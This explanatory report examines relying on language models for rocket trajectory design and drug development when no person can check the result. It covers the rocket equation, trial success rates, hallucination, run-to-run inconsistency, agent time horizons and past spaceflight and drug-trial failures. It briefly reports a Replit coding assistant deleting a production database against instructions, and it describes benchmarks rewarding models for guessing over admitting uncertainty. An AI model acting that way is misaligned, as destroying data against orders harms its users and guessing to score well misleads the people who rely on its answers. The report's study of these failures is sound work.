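# Relying on language models where people cannot check the result: rocket trajectories and drug development

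## The two tasks, and when a person cannot check the result

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that produces its output piece by piece, often with the help of tools such as a code interpreter. Engineers have begun to use LLMs to plan spacecraft manoeuvres, and chemists and biologists use them to propose hypotheses and design experiments. A wrong engine burn can lead to the loss of a spacecraft, and a wrong claim about a drug can lead to years of wasted trials or to injured patients.

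The usual safeguard is for a person to check the result before anyone acts on it, but sometimes no person can. Delegation here means acting on a model's result that no person has checked.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the process (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*). The digits of a number are generated the same way as words, and two runs on the same question can give different answers.

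The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into stages. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and other data, then refine it with worked examples and rewards for good outputs. For mathematics and programming, they can reward the model automatically when its answer is correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This takes more computing and helps with problems that can be split into smaller ones, though the steps can also stray from the problem or repeat.

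When the model can write and run code, it writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the output is added to the text from which the model continues. The interpreter does the arithmetic as precisely as any other computer program would. The model still chooses the equation, supplies the input values and their units, and works out what the output means. An engineer can also keep the program, read it and run it again.

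### Calculation and discovery

A calculation task has an answer that someone can confirm by recomputing it or substituting it into known equations. The answer to a discovery task is a new claim about the world, which only an experiment or observation can confirm. The distinction depends on how hard an answer is to confirm and has little to do with how hard it was to find. Searching for the route between two orbits that uses the least fuel may take hours, but solving the equations of motion once shows whether a given route reaches its target. No known equation can calculate how a drug will affect patients' health from the structure of its molecule.

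Real projects mix the two. A trajectory depends on measured engine performance, and a drug programme involves plenty of arithmetic, from doses to statistics. The labels therefore apply to individual results rather than whole fields.

### The trajectory case

A spacecraft's state consists of its position and velocity, three numbers each. Known laws of motion determine how the state changes over time, and the engines alter it by changing the velocity. Delta-v is the total change in velocity the engines must supply for a manoeuvre or a mission.

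*PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design problem in a form typical of the field. It divides the flight into time steps, and a known function gives each state from the previous state and the burn made there. The designer fixes the first and last states and adds constraints, such as a zone around the target that the spacecraft must not enter. An optimiser then searches for the burns that meet these conditions with the smallest total delta-v. A second program, written by somebody else, can replay the flight from the list of burns.

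Designers economise on delta-v because of what it costs in propellant, and the rocket equation gives that cost:

Δv = I_sp × g₀ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here I_sp is the specific impulse, a measure in seconds of how much push an engine gets out of its propellant, and g₀ is the standard acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface, 9.81 metres per second squared. Their product is the effective exhaust velocity. The mass is m₀ before the burn, including propellant, and m₁ after it, and ln is the natural logarithm.

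NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives its formula by balancing momentum. When a rocket throws out a little exhaust, its velocity rises by the exhaust velocity times the fraction of its mass that it has lost. Adding up these small gains as the rocket goes from full to empty produces the logarithm in the formula.

Solved for the mass ratio, the equation is m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / (I_sp × g₀)), so the ratio grows exponentially with delta-v. In a textbook exercise from Embry-Riddle's *Worked Examples*, an engine with a specific impulse of 325 seconds must supply 6,000 metres per second. The mass ratio is 6.57, so the rocket needs 5.57 tonnes of propellant for every tonne that remains at the end. If the requirement rises by a tenth, to 6,600 metres per second, the ratio becomes 7.93 and the rocket needs about a quarter more propellant. A small error in delta-v therefore causes a proportionally larger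 error in propellant.

NASA's page also shows how easily a reader can check this kind of work. Its launch example gives a mass ratio of 10, which means the rocket is 90% propellant. A pocket calculator gives 9.2 for the same inputs, and the difference is harmless rounding. The page's final equation is correct, but its definition of the effective exhaust velocity has a misprint that puts one term over the wrong denominator. The units then don't match, and anyone who substitutes the definition into the line above it will notice.

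Even here, recomputation can miss errors. The ideal equation leaves out air resistance and gravity. NASA corrects for gravity in a burn straight upwards by subtracting g₀ times the burn time, or almost a kilometre per second for a 100-second burn. Repeating the ideal calculation would only reproduce the wrong number. A model can also solve the wrong problem. PLUTO, a Stanford tool in which an LLM turns plain-language requests into constraints for an optimiser, returned a trajectory for all 50 test requests, but only 94% of those trajectories both passed the numerical checks and matched the intent of the request. Brosius and colleagues point out that a trajectory can satisfy a constraint that misstates the user's intent.

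### The drug case

Drug development usually starts from a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity influences a disease. Chemists then look for a candidate, a molecule that acts on the target and that patients can tolerate. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites an industry estimate that only one or two of every 10,000 substances synthesised in laboratories become medicines.

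Researchers test promising candidates in animals, looking for toxicity and signs of benefit, but animals are an imperfect guide to people. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 19% of serious human side effects were found in animals. It attributes 77% of failures in human trials to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect. Several of its authors work for groups or firms that favour alternatives to animal testing, which may have influenced what they emphasise, but it is widely accepted that many candidates succeed in animals and then fail in people.

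Before the first human trial in the United States, the developer submits the animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers have 30 days to respond. Three phases of trials follow. Their size and length in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research. The success rates are for 2014 to 2023 and come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024).

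| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? | 47.3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs of benefit, and which side effects occur? | 28.0% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug help a defined group of patients? | 55.0% |

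Regulators approve 91.8% of the applications that follow. Multiplying the four rates shows that 6.7% of the programmes that enter Phase 1 end in approval. Earlier editions of the same analysis reported 10.4%, 9.6% and 7.9%. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a programme, so a drug tried against three diseases and approved for one counts as two failures and one success. The share of drugs approved for at least one disease is therefore higher than 6.7%.

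Manufacturing has to develop alongside the trials, starting from the milligrams that a laboratory makes. The online textbook *Overview of Drug Development* describes how a factory has to make batch after batch of the same substance, control its impurities, and keep records that an inspector can verify. The rules for this are called good manufacturing practice (GMP).

The whole process takes more than 13 years on average, according to Filipova and colleagues. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, while success rates across the industry held steady. Part of the delay comes from gaps between trials, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these had grown by three months.

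### Four reasons why human checking fails

People stop being able to check results for four reasons, which are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one does not help with another.

People cannot check a result in time when events move too fast or happen too far away. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from the Earth, and a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. Even if a controller responds to a fault as soon as it becomes visible on Earth, the response arrives about 25 minutes after the fault occurred. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an announcement about two drives whose waypoints came from a generative model, notes that this delay makes it impossible to steer a rover in real time. More staff would not shorten the delay. People can check the plan before they send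 it, but after that the spacecraft has to rely on what is on board.

There can also be too many results for a person to check, even if each one is easy to judge. Before those drives of a few hundred metres, engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. At one variable a second, a person would need almost six days without a break to check them all. A reviewer can check a sample or write software to go through them, in which case the errors caught depend on the quality of the software.

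A result may also go unchecked because no available person has the expertise. An order to approach a satellite slowly, circle it for two orbits and withdraw to 50 metres leaves much unspecified, including the duration of each phase, the waypoints in between and the safety constraints. Specialists fill in these details today. Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), who use a similar command as an example in *OrbitTAMP*, expect the number of specialists to limit operations as satellites multiply. Tools such as PLUTO are meant for users who could not write the equations themselves, yet PLUTO relies on the user to notice a misread request. Recognising a wrong manoeuvre on a plot takes less skill than formulating the right one, but a user with no relevant skill cannot do either.

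Lastly, the evidence needed to check a result may not exist until years later. A side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand will probably not occur among the few hundred participants in a Phase 2 trial. The FDA guide says that less common side effects can go unnoticed until the larger and longer Phase 3 studies, and Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, from the University of Florida, adds that nobody can have complete safety information even at approval. Before that evidence exists, even an expert with unlimited time and every available document could not check the result.

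### Signing off and finding the error

Organisations often respond to this by requiring someone to sign off on the result. A signature settles who is responsible, and it may make people more careful. Whether it stops errors depends on whether the signer could have found them with the material and time available.

The FDA divides the review of a new trial application among specialists. The team includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist, a specialist in how the body absorbs and excretes drugs, a chemist and, when the product requires one, a microbiologist. A project manager coordinates them. Nobody expects the project manager to spot an impurity or the chemist to catch a flaw in the trial's statistics, and a signature from either would give little assurance about anything outside their own part of the review.

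An engineer who approves a list of half a million values after glancing at the summary has in effect approved the software that wrote the summary. If the person signing could not have found an error, the organisation has delegated the decision to the software, even if the form records a person's approval. If they could have found it, the organisation should still measure how likely they are to do so, for instance by adding known errors to the material they check.

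### The decisions to take, in order

Someone considering delegation has six things to settle, and each depends on the ones before it. For example, they cannot judge whether a check is good enough until they know what error rate is acceptable given the consequences.

1. Write down the question that the model is to answer, with which inputs and for which decision. This statement is the context of use, and it should make plain whether the answer is a calculation or a discovery.
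2. Find out how models go wrong on work of this kind.
3. Set the error budget, which is the largest probability of an undetected error that the consequences allow, and divide it over the steps of the work. An undetected error is a wrong result that passes every check and that someone then acts on.
4. Choose the checks. A check can be a recomputation, a proof, a simulation, an experiment, a second model or a person, and it is of little use if it repeats the model's own mistakes.
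5. Decide how many test cases the model and its checks must get through before anyone relies on them, and do so before the results come in.
6. Arrange what happens when a check rejects a result and nobody can step in. The system may stop, fall back on an older method or carry on with a reduced task, and on some missions stopping is itself dangerous.

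## How language models go wrong in technical work

Four kinds of error matter most to someone deciding whether to delegate work to a language model. The model may invent a plausible fact, solve a different problem from the one the user meant, drop a constraint partway through, or give a different answer when run again. Each error has its own cause, so a tool that prevents one may not prevent the others.

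In *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) gave GPT-4, then among the strongest models, 47 computational physics problems like those a doctoral student might get in a take-home exam, some of them about planetary orbits. They judged 70 to 90% of the lines of code to be correct and relevant, but only about 40% of the solutions might have earned a pass. Current models do far better, so these rates are out of date, but the mistakes are still instructive. GPT-4 mishandled units, called software modules that did not exist, chose the length of a simulation without any physical reason, and could not reliably define when a simulation should stop.

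### Invented facts

A made-up module is a typical error because its name follows the same pattern as the names of real ones. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example with no pattern to follow. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

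Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Anyone who had a model that wrote only valid statements could use it to sort valid statements from false ones, by accepting whatever the model rates as sufficiently probable. Where nobody could learn to sort them, the model must therefore also make errors when it writes. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

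error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two corrections

Half the statements in the sorting test are valid, and half are random false ones. The bound includes two corrections. The first is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because 364 of 365 dates are wrong. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then no longer imitate the training text.

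Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once.

Technical work relies on many facts that appear in few documents. The measured solubility of an obscure compound may appear in only one, while the boiling point of water appears in countless documents. A model is therefore most likely to invent the numbers that a specialist would have to look up. The theorem doesn't apply exactly here, because physical properties follow patterns and a model can often estimate them from similar substances. That may make an invented value closer to the truth, but also harder to spot.

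Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responded "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use for discovery, where the answer is not in any database.

### The wrong problem and the dropped constraint

A request in ordinary language leaves many details unspecified, and the model has to fill them in. The requests that PLUTO misinterpreted are one example, and the simulation lengths in Ali-Dib and Menou's tests are a subtler one. Whether a planetary system counts as stable depends on the period considered, so a simulation that stops too early can run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

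Sometimes the model violates a condition that the user did state. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Such an instruction may be one sentence among many thousands of tokens, and nothing in the way a model generates text guarantees that the instruction will affect every later step. A conventional optimiser, by contrast, either satisfies the constraints in its equations or reports failure.

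Code tools help with only some of this, because they can do the arithmetic correctly on the wrong equation. In the earlier rocket exercise, a model working digit by digit could make a mistake computing e^(6,000 / (325 × 9.81)), whereas an interpreter will return 6.57 every time. But that equation leaves out gravity. If the rocket must actually gain 6,000 metres per second in a 100-second burn straight upwards, gravity takes away another 981 metres per second, so the engine has to supply 6,981. The mass ratio is then 8.93, and the rocket needs 42% more propellant than the program calculated.

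An interpreter also catches some invented facts. A call to a non-existent module stops the program with an error message, which the model can use to fix the code. An invented density or reaction rate causes no error, because the program runs whether or not the number is correct. Most unit errors, a recurring hazard in trajectory code, also go undetected. The errors that remain when a model uses code tools are mainly errors of formulation, such as a wrong equation, a wrong input or a missing condition. These are harder to see in the output than arithmetic mistakes because the numbers are internally consistent.

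### Different answers to the same question

Some variation between runs comes from drawing each token at random. Setting the temperature parameter to zero makes the software take the most probable token every time, but the answers often still differ. Computers round their numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the machine adds the terms, and that order can change with the number of other requests on the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and that choice then affects the rest of the answer.

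Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured how much the results vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026, and ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, in which the model serves airline customers and can change their bookings. The group used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

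Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of the five agree, and 0.04 if three do. This corrects an error in the group's preprint, which scored every mixed result as zero. Agents' averages over tasks range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can score high while failing most tasks. The least accurate one solves 16.7% of tasks but still averages 0.80 because it usually fails all five runs.

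Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a consistency of 0.829 for a more capable agent. With five runs per task, that means the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between 18% and 27% of the tasks, depending on how evenly the successes and failures were split. On roughly one task in five, then, a successful trial run would not guarantee that the next run would succeed.

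Models can also lose accuracy when a request is worded differently. The group had GPT-4o rewrite the requests with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments people use when they type, while keeping all the information. This made several models much less accurate on GAIA, although the same models coped well when the group made tools time out or return errors. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to rewording on τ-bench, where only a narrow range of actions is possible, so a slight misreading does less damage than it could on an open-ended research question.

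### Guessing, and declining to answer

Developers refine a model after pretraining, partly to stop it inventing things. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who optimise for such scores will produce models that guess, just as exams with no penalty for wrong answers lead students to guess.

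They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t, so the model scores best by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. A mistake loses 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 999 points at 99.9%, which is closer to what an engineer might want.

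This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of the problem would disappear if the grading changed. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and know the training process firsthand, but they also have a reason to shift some of the blame to the people who write benchmarks. The argument fits invented facts best. When a model sets up a problem wrongly, it may assign its answer a high probability, and then no scoring rule would favor abstaining.

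To abstain at the right moments, a model needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means its stated confidence matches its success rate, so answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed.

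Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination is usually measured by how often a success has higher confidence than a failure, where 0.5 is chance. It improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 reached 0.720, compared with 0.567 for GPT-5.2 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

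That is real progress, but it leaves more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order or tied. The group also calculated how accuracy would change if each agent declined the tasks it was least confident about. On τ-bench, most models gained no more than they would have by declining at random, while on GAIA most gained a little. A person with limited time can sensibly use a model's stated confidence to choose what to check first, but using it to decide what to leave unchecked would let too many failures through.

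### Capability and reliability

Language models' capability (what they can do at all) and reliability (how dependably they do it) have diverged. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems and later solved the last problem that no model had solved. These results show that LLMs can do difficult mathematics.

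In the same month, OpenAI gave figures for its agents' research work. Over half of the successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours had needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). Those successes are not evidence that agents can complete such tasks unsupervised. Readers of a success rate for long tasks should therefore check whether it includes runs in which a person intervened.

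These results are consistent with each other. A FrontierMath problem includes everything the solver needs and has one definite answer, so it is a calculation task in the sense used here. That leaves little room to solve the wrong problem. Research work, by contrast, involves vague goals, missing information and long chains of actions.

The Princeton data show a similar gap on identical tasks. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable overall than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem and use a different one each time.

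Two models with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users. Suppose each fails on a tenth of its tasks. If one always fails on the same group of tasks, its user can identify the group and keep those tasks away from it. This isn't possible with a model that fails on a different tenth each day. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but they argue that models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

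The group tested the models on airline bookings and web searches, which differ greatly from orbital mechanics and pharmacology, and used a single set of surrounding software for each model. Their numbers therefore do not apply to rocket trajectories or drug development. Anyone can still apply their method to both, for example by running the same trajectory request five times.

### How small errors add up

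Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and any single failure ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. To raise that to 99%, each step has to succeed 99.99% of the time, a failure rate one hundred times lower.

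In real tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and go back. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises to 90%. But repair depends on feedback. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the evaluation organisation METR introduced its measure of task length, found that newer models adapted much better to their own mistakes but still struggled where feedback was unclear. Code that crashes gives clear feedback, while a mistaken assumption about how a disease works may produce none for years.

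Steps can also share a cause of failure. A model that misreads the reference frame in the first line of a trajectory problem will carry the error through all later steps, so a hundred steps fail together. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it does not apply to such cases.

### Time horizons and the 99% question

Steps are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It runs agents on many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

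Someone considering delegation wants the horizon at 99% or higher. Toby Ord, a philosopher, offered a way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that the task contains. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

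success rate = 0.5^(t / h)

In this model, the task length at a required success rate p is t = h × log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 5.2 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes, and the 99.9% horizon is 1.4 minutes. Even under this optimistic model, an agent could do very little work unsupervised at high reliability.

Assuming a constant failure rate is optimistic because measured success falls faster as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 16 hours or more. A constant rate would then give an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR measured about 3.1. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and if the true 50% horizon is longer, the constant rate overestimates the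 80% horizon by even more. An earlier METR paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant rate implies a factor of about three.

Ord has since given the model up. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve named after Weibull:

success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

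The constant rate is the special case k = 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, and below 1 for every model he tested. A lower k means more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones, which are the tasks that matter for high reliability. METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better still:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The table compares the three. The Weibull and log-logistic columns come from drawing each curve through just two points, 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, which gives k = 0.69 for the Weibull and β = 0.84 for the log-logistic.

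| Required success rate | Constant rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR's 2025 paper had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. In Hamilton's fits, which use all the data, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". That seems right, and these curves support no estimate more precise than "a few minutes, or perhaps much less".

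A value of k below 1 can arise even when the failure rate is constant within each task, so it doesn't show that an agent that has survived the first hour is safer in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this can happen when some tasks are much harder than others. The hard tasks already cause failures among short tasks, while the remaining successes among long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The average curve therefore flattens just as it would if the risk fell during each task.

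Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty. Requiring four successes should then cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon fell only by a factor of about 2.4. That suggests either that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on or that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Zhao's own estimates reject a constant or falling risk for the five frontier models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The estimates also assume that runs are independent, but runs launched together on the same servers may not be.

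The cause of the failures doesn't change the measured success rates on short tasks, so it doesn't improve the constant-rate figures, but it does affect how to use them. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated runs in METR's data all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs of equally hard tasks would have agreed in about 60%. Much of an agent's failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that it fails repeatedly. A 90% success rate on one-hour tasks may mean that the agent nearly always completes nine out of ten and nearly always fails the other. Someone who wants to delegate one recurring calculation needs to know which group it belongs to, and they can't learn that from a time horizon averaged over other people's software tasks.

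## Setting the error rate that the consequences allow

The acceptable rate of undetected errors depends on how much damage one of them could do. A model that gives one wrong answer in a hundred may be good enough to sort a reading list but far too unreliable to time an engine burn. Such errors occurred in spaceflight and medicine long before language models existed, and official inquiries established how several of them went undetected. Two of the accidents below began with a wrong entry in a data file. The third involved a correct number with a wrong claim behind it.

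### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

In December 1998 NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter. During the nine-month flight, small thrusters fired periodically to slow the flywheels that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. To predict its path, the navigators needed the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time), which a program on the ground supplied in a file.

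According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification called for newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the asymmetrical solar array. The navigators aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. The investigators later estimated that it passed at 57 kilometres, and it could survive no lower than 80. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* gives the spacecraft's cost as $125 million.

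The navigators had evidence of the error for months. Format faults made the file unusable until April 1999, but within a week of first using it they could tell that it understated the firings. They could not measure by how much, because the Doppler shift of a radio signal shows only motion along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The spacecraft's own computer had calculated the same velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of those data until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of using the formal system for reporting anomalies. An hour before the engine fired, their estimate of the closest approach had fallen to as little as 110 kilometres, still above the survivable limit. The team talked about an emergency burn to raise the path but had not prepared one.

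In a second report, NASA (2000) linked the loss to cuts in money and staff, and to a lack of the discipline that might have made up for them. The investigators assumed that every spacecraft project makes mistakes, and they faulted this project because its checks missed one. Edward Stone, director of the laboratory that ran the mission, took the same view. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes him on "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

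### Titan IV B-32, 1999

Five months before that loss, the US Air Force launched a Milstar military communications satellite on a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage. The satellite cost about $800 million and the launcher $433 million. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the MIT engineer Leveson uses the Air Force's accident report to retrace how the mission failed.

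An engineer at Lockheed Martin had to combine more than 700 constants into one database for the flight. Some should have come from an electronic file, but it was no longer at the location given in a memo from over a year earlier. The engineer started from a different file and typed in five values by hand for a filter for the roll rate, the speed at which the stage turns about its long axis. For one of them, the engineer entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

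With that constant, the filter reduced every roll measurement to roughly zero. Without roll feedback, the control software sent the wrong commands and the stage began to tumble. The stage used up the propellant for its steering thrusters and released the satellite into a useless orbit, with a highest point of 3,347 miles instead of the 22,300 the mission needed.

The wrong constant got through six reviews.

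| Review | What the reviewers did | Why the constant passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off by a control engineer | Compared a printout of the flight values with the design memo by eye | The two lists wrote the numbers in different formats |
| Quality assurance | Confirmed that the sign-off had all its signatures | Nobody looked at the values |
| Contractor's system test | Ran the flight software with a simulated filter | The simulation used the correct design value |
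| Independent verification in Denver | Ran the software with default constants, and compared the flight values before and after a format conversion | The conversion test compared the wrong value with itself |
| Independent verification in Cleveland | Examined the design | The design document had the correct value |
| Rate check on launch day | Tested whether the gyroscopes sensed the Earth's rotation | The test program used default constants |

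Either simulation would have exposed the error if the testers had loaded the real flight values. They could have, but both groups believed their equipment or method did not allow it. A week before launch, a guidance engineer at the launch site also noticed that the roll rates looked too low and reported it by voice mail and email. The engineers who received her message assumed that a recent change of values explained the difference and never asked for the data. The rocket did not need the filter. The satellite's manufacturer had withdrawn its request for it, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency.

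If six reviews each missed one error in ten, independently, all six would miss only one in a million. In this case, five of the six could not have caught the error no matter how carefully people did them, so the number of reviews is a poor guide to the miss rate.

### TGN1412, 2006

The first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, began on 13 March 2006 (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). Staff at a private research unit in a London hospital gave the drug to six healthy volunteers and a placebo to two others. All six who received the drug had life-threatening reactions, while the two given the placebo had none (The Scientist, *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*). All six suffered multiple organ failure (BMJ, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

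BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that the British medicines regulator, which investigated first, found no contamination or manufacturing fault and concluded that the researchers had followed the approved protocol and given the correct dose. Recalculating the dose would only have confirmed the figure. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 500 times less than the 50 milligrams per kilogram that had not harmed animals.

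The claim that a dose with that margin would be safe for people was wrong. A government expert group concluded that the antibody had acted on its intended target and set off a flood of immune signals. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the group explained that the hazard arose because a drug whose mechanism is specific to one species will have weaker effects in others. Later laboratory work showed that the antibody provoked human blood cells only if researchers presented it in a suitable way, such as fixed to a plastic surface. By that test, the supposedly low first dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most.

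This was an error of discovery, and the right laboratory experiment might have revealed it before the trial. The expert group also advised giving a high-risk drug to one person and allowing time for a reaction before dosing the next, to limit the damage if such an error goes undetected, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

### From a wrong result to its consequences

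The size of a numerical error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, describes 47 incidents of unintended software behaviour since 1962, most of them in aerospace. Before the Gemini 5 flight of 1965, a programmer entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees a day instead of 360.98, an error of 0.3%. The capsule landed 130 kilometres short, even though the crew steered to compensate. In 1991 a rounding error in the clock of a Patriot missile battery grew to 0.34 seconds in about 100 hours, or one part in a million. The battery failed to intercept an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. On three Space Shuttle flights, engineers had adjusted an engine coefficient in the wrong direction, but the engines only underperformed slightly.

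The grading therefore has to start from how the result will be used, so the context of use comes first. For the Mars orbiter's file, it could have been a single sentence: the program reports the impulse of each thruster firing in newton-seconds, and navigators use it to predict the closest approach to Mars and plan course corrections. Naming the unit gives a tester something to check the file against. The project had a specification that named the unit, but the developers did not use it properly in testing, so a written statement alone is no protection.

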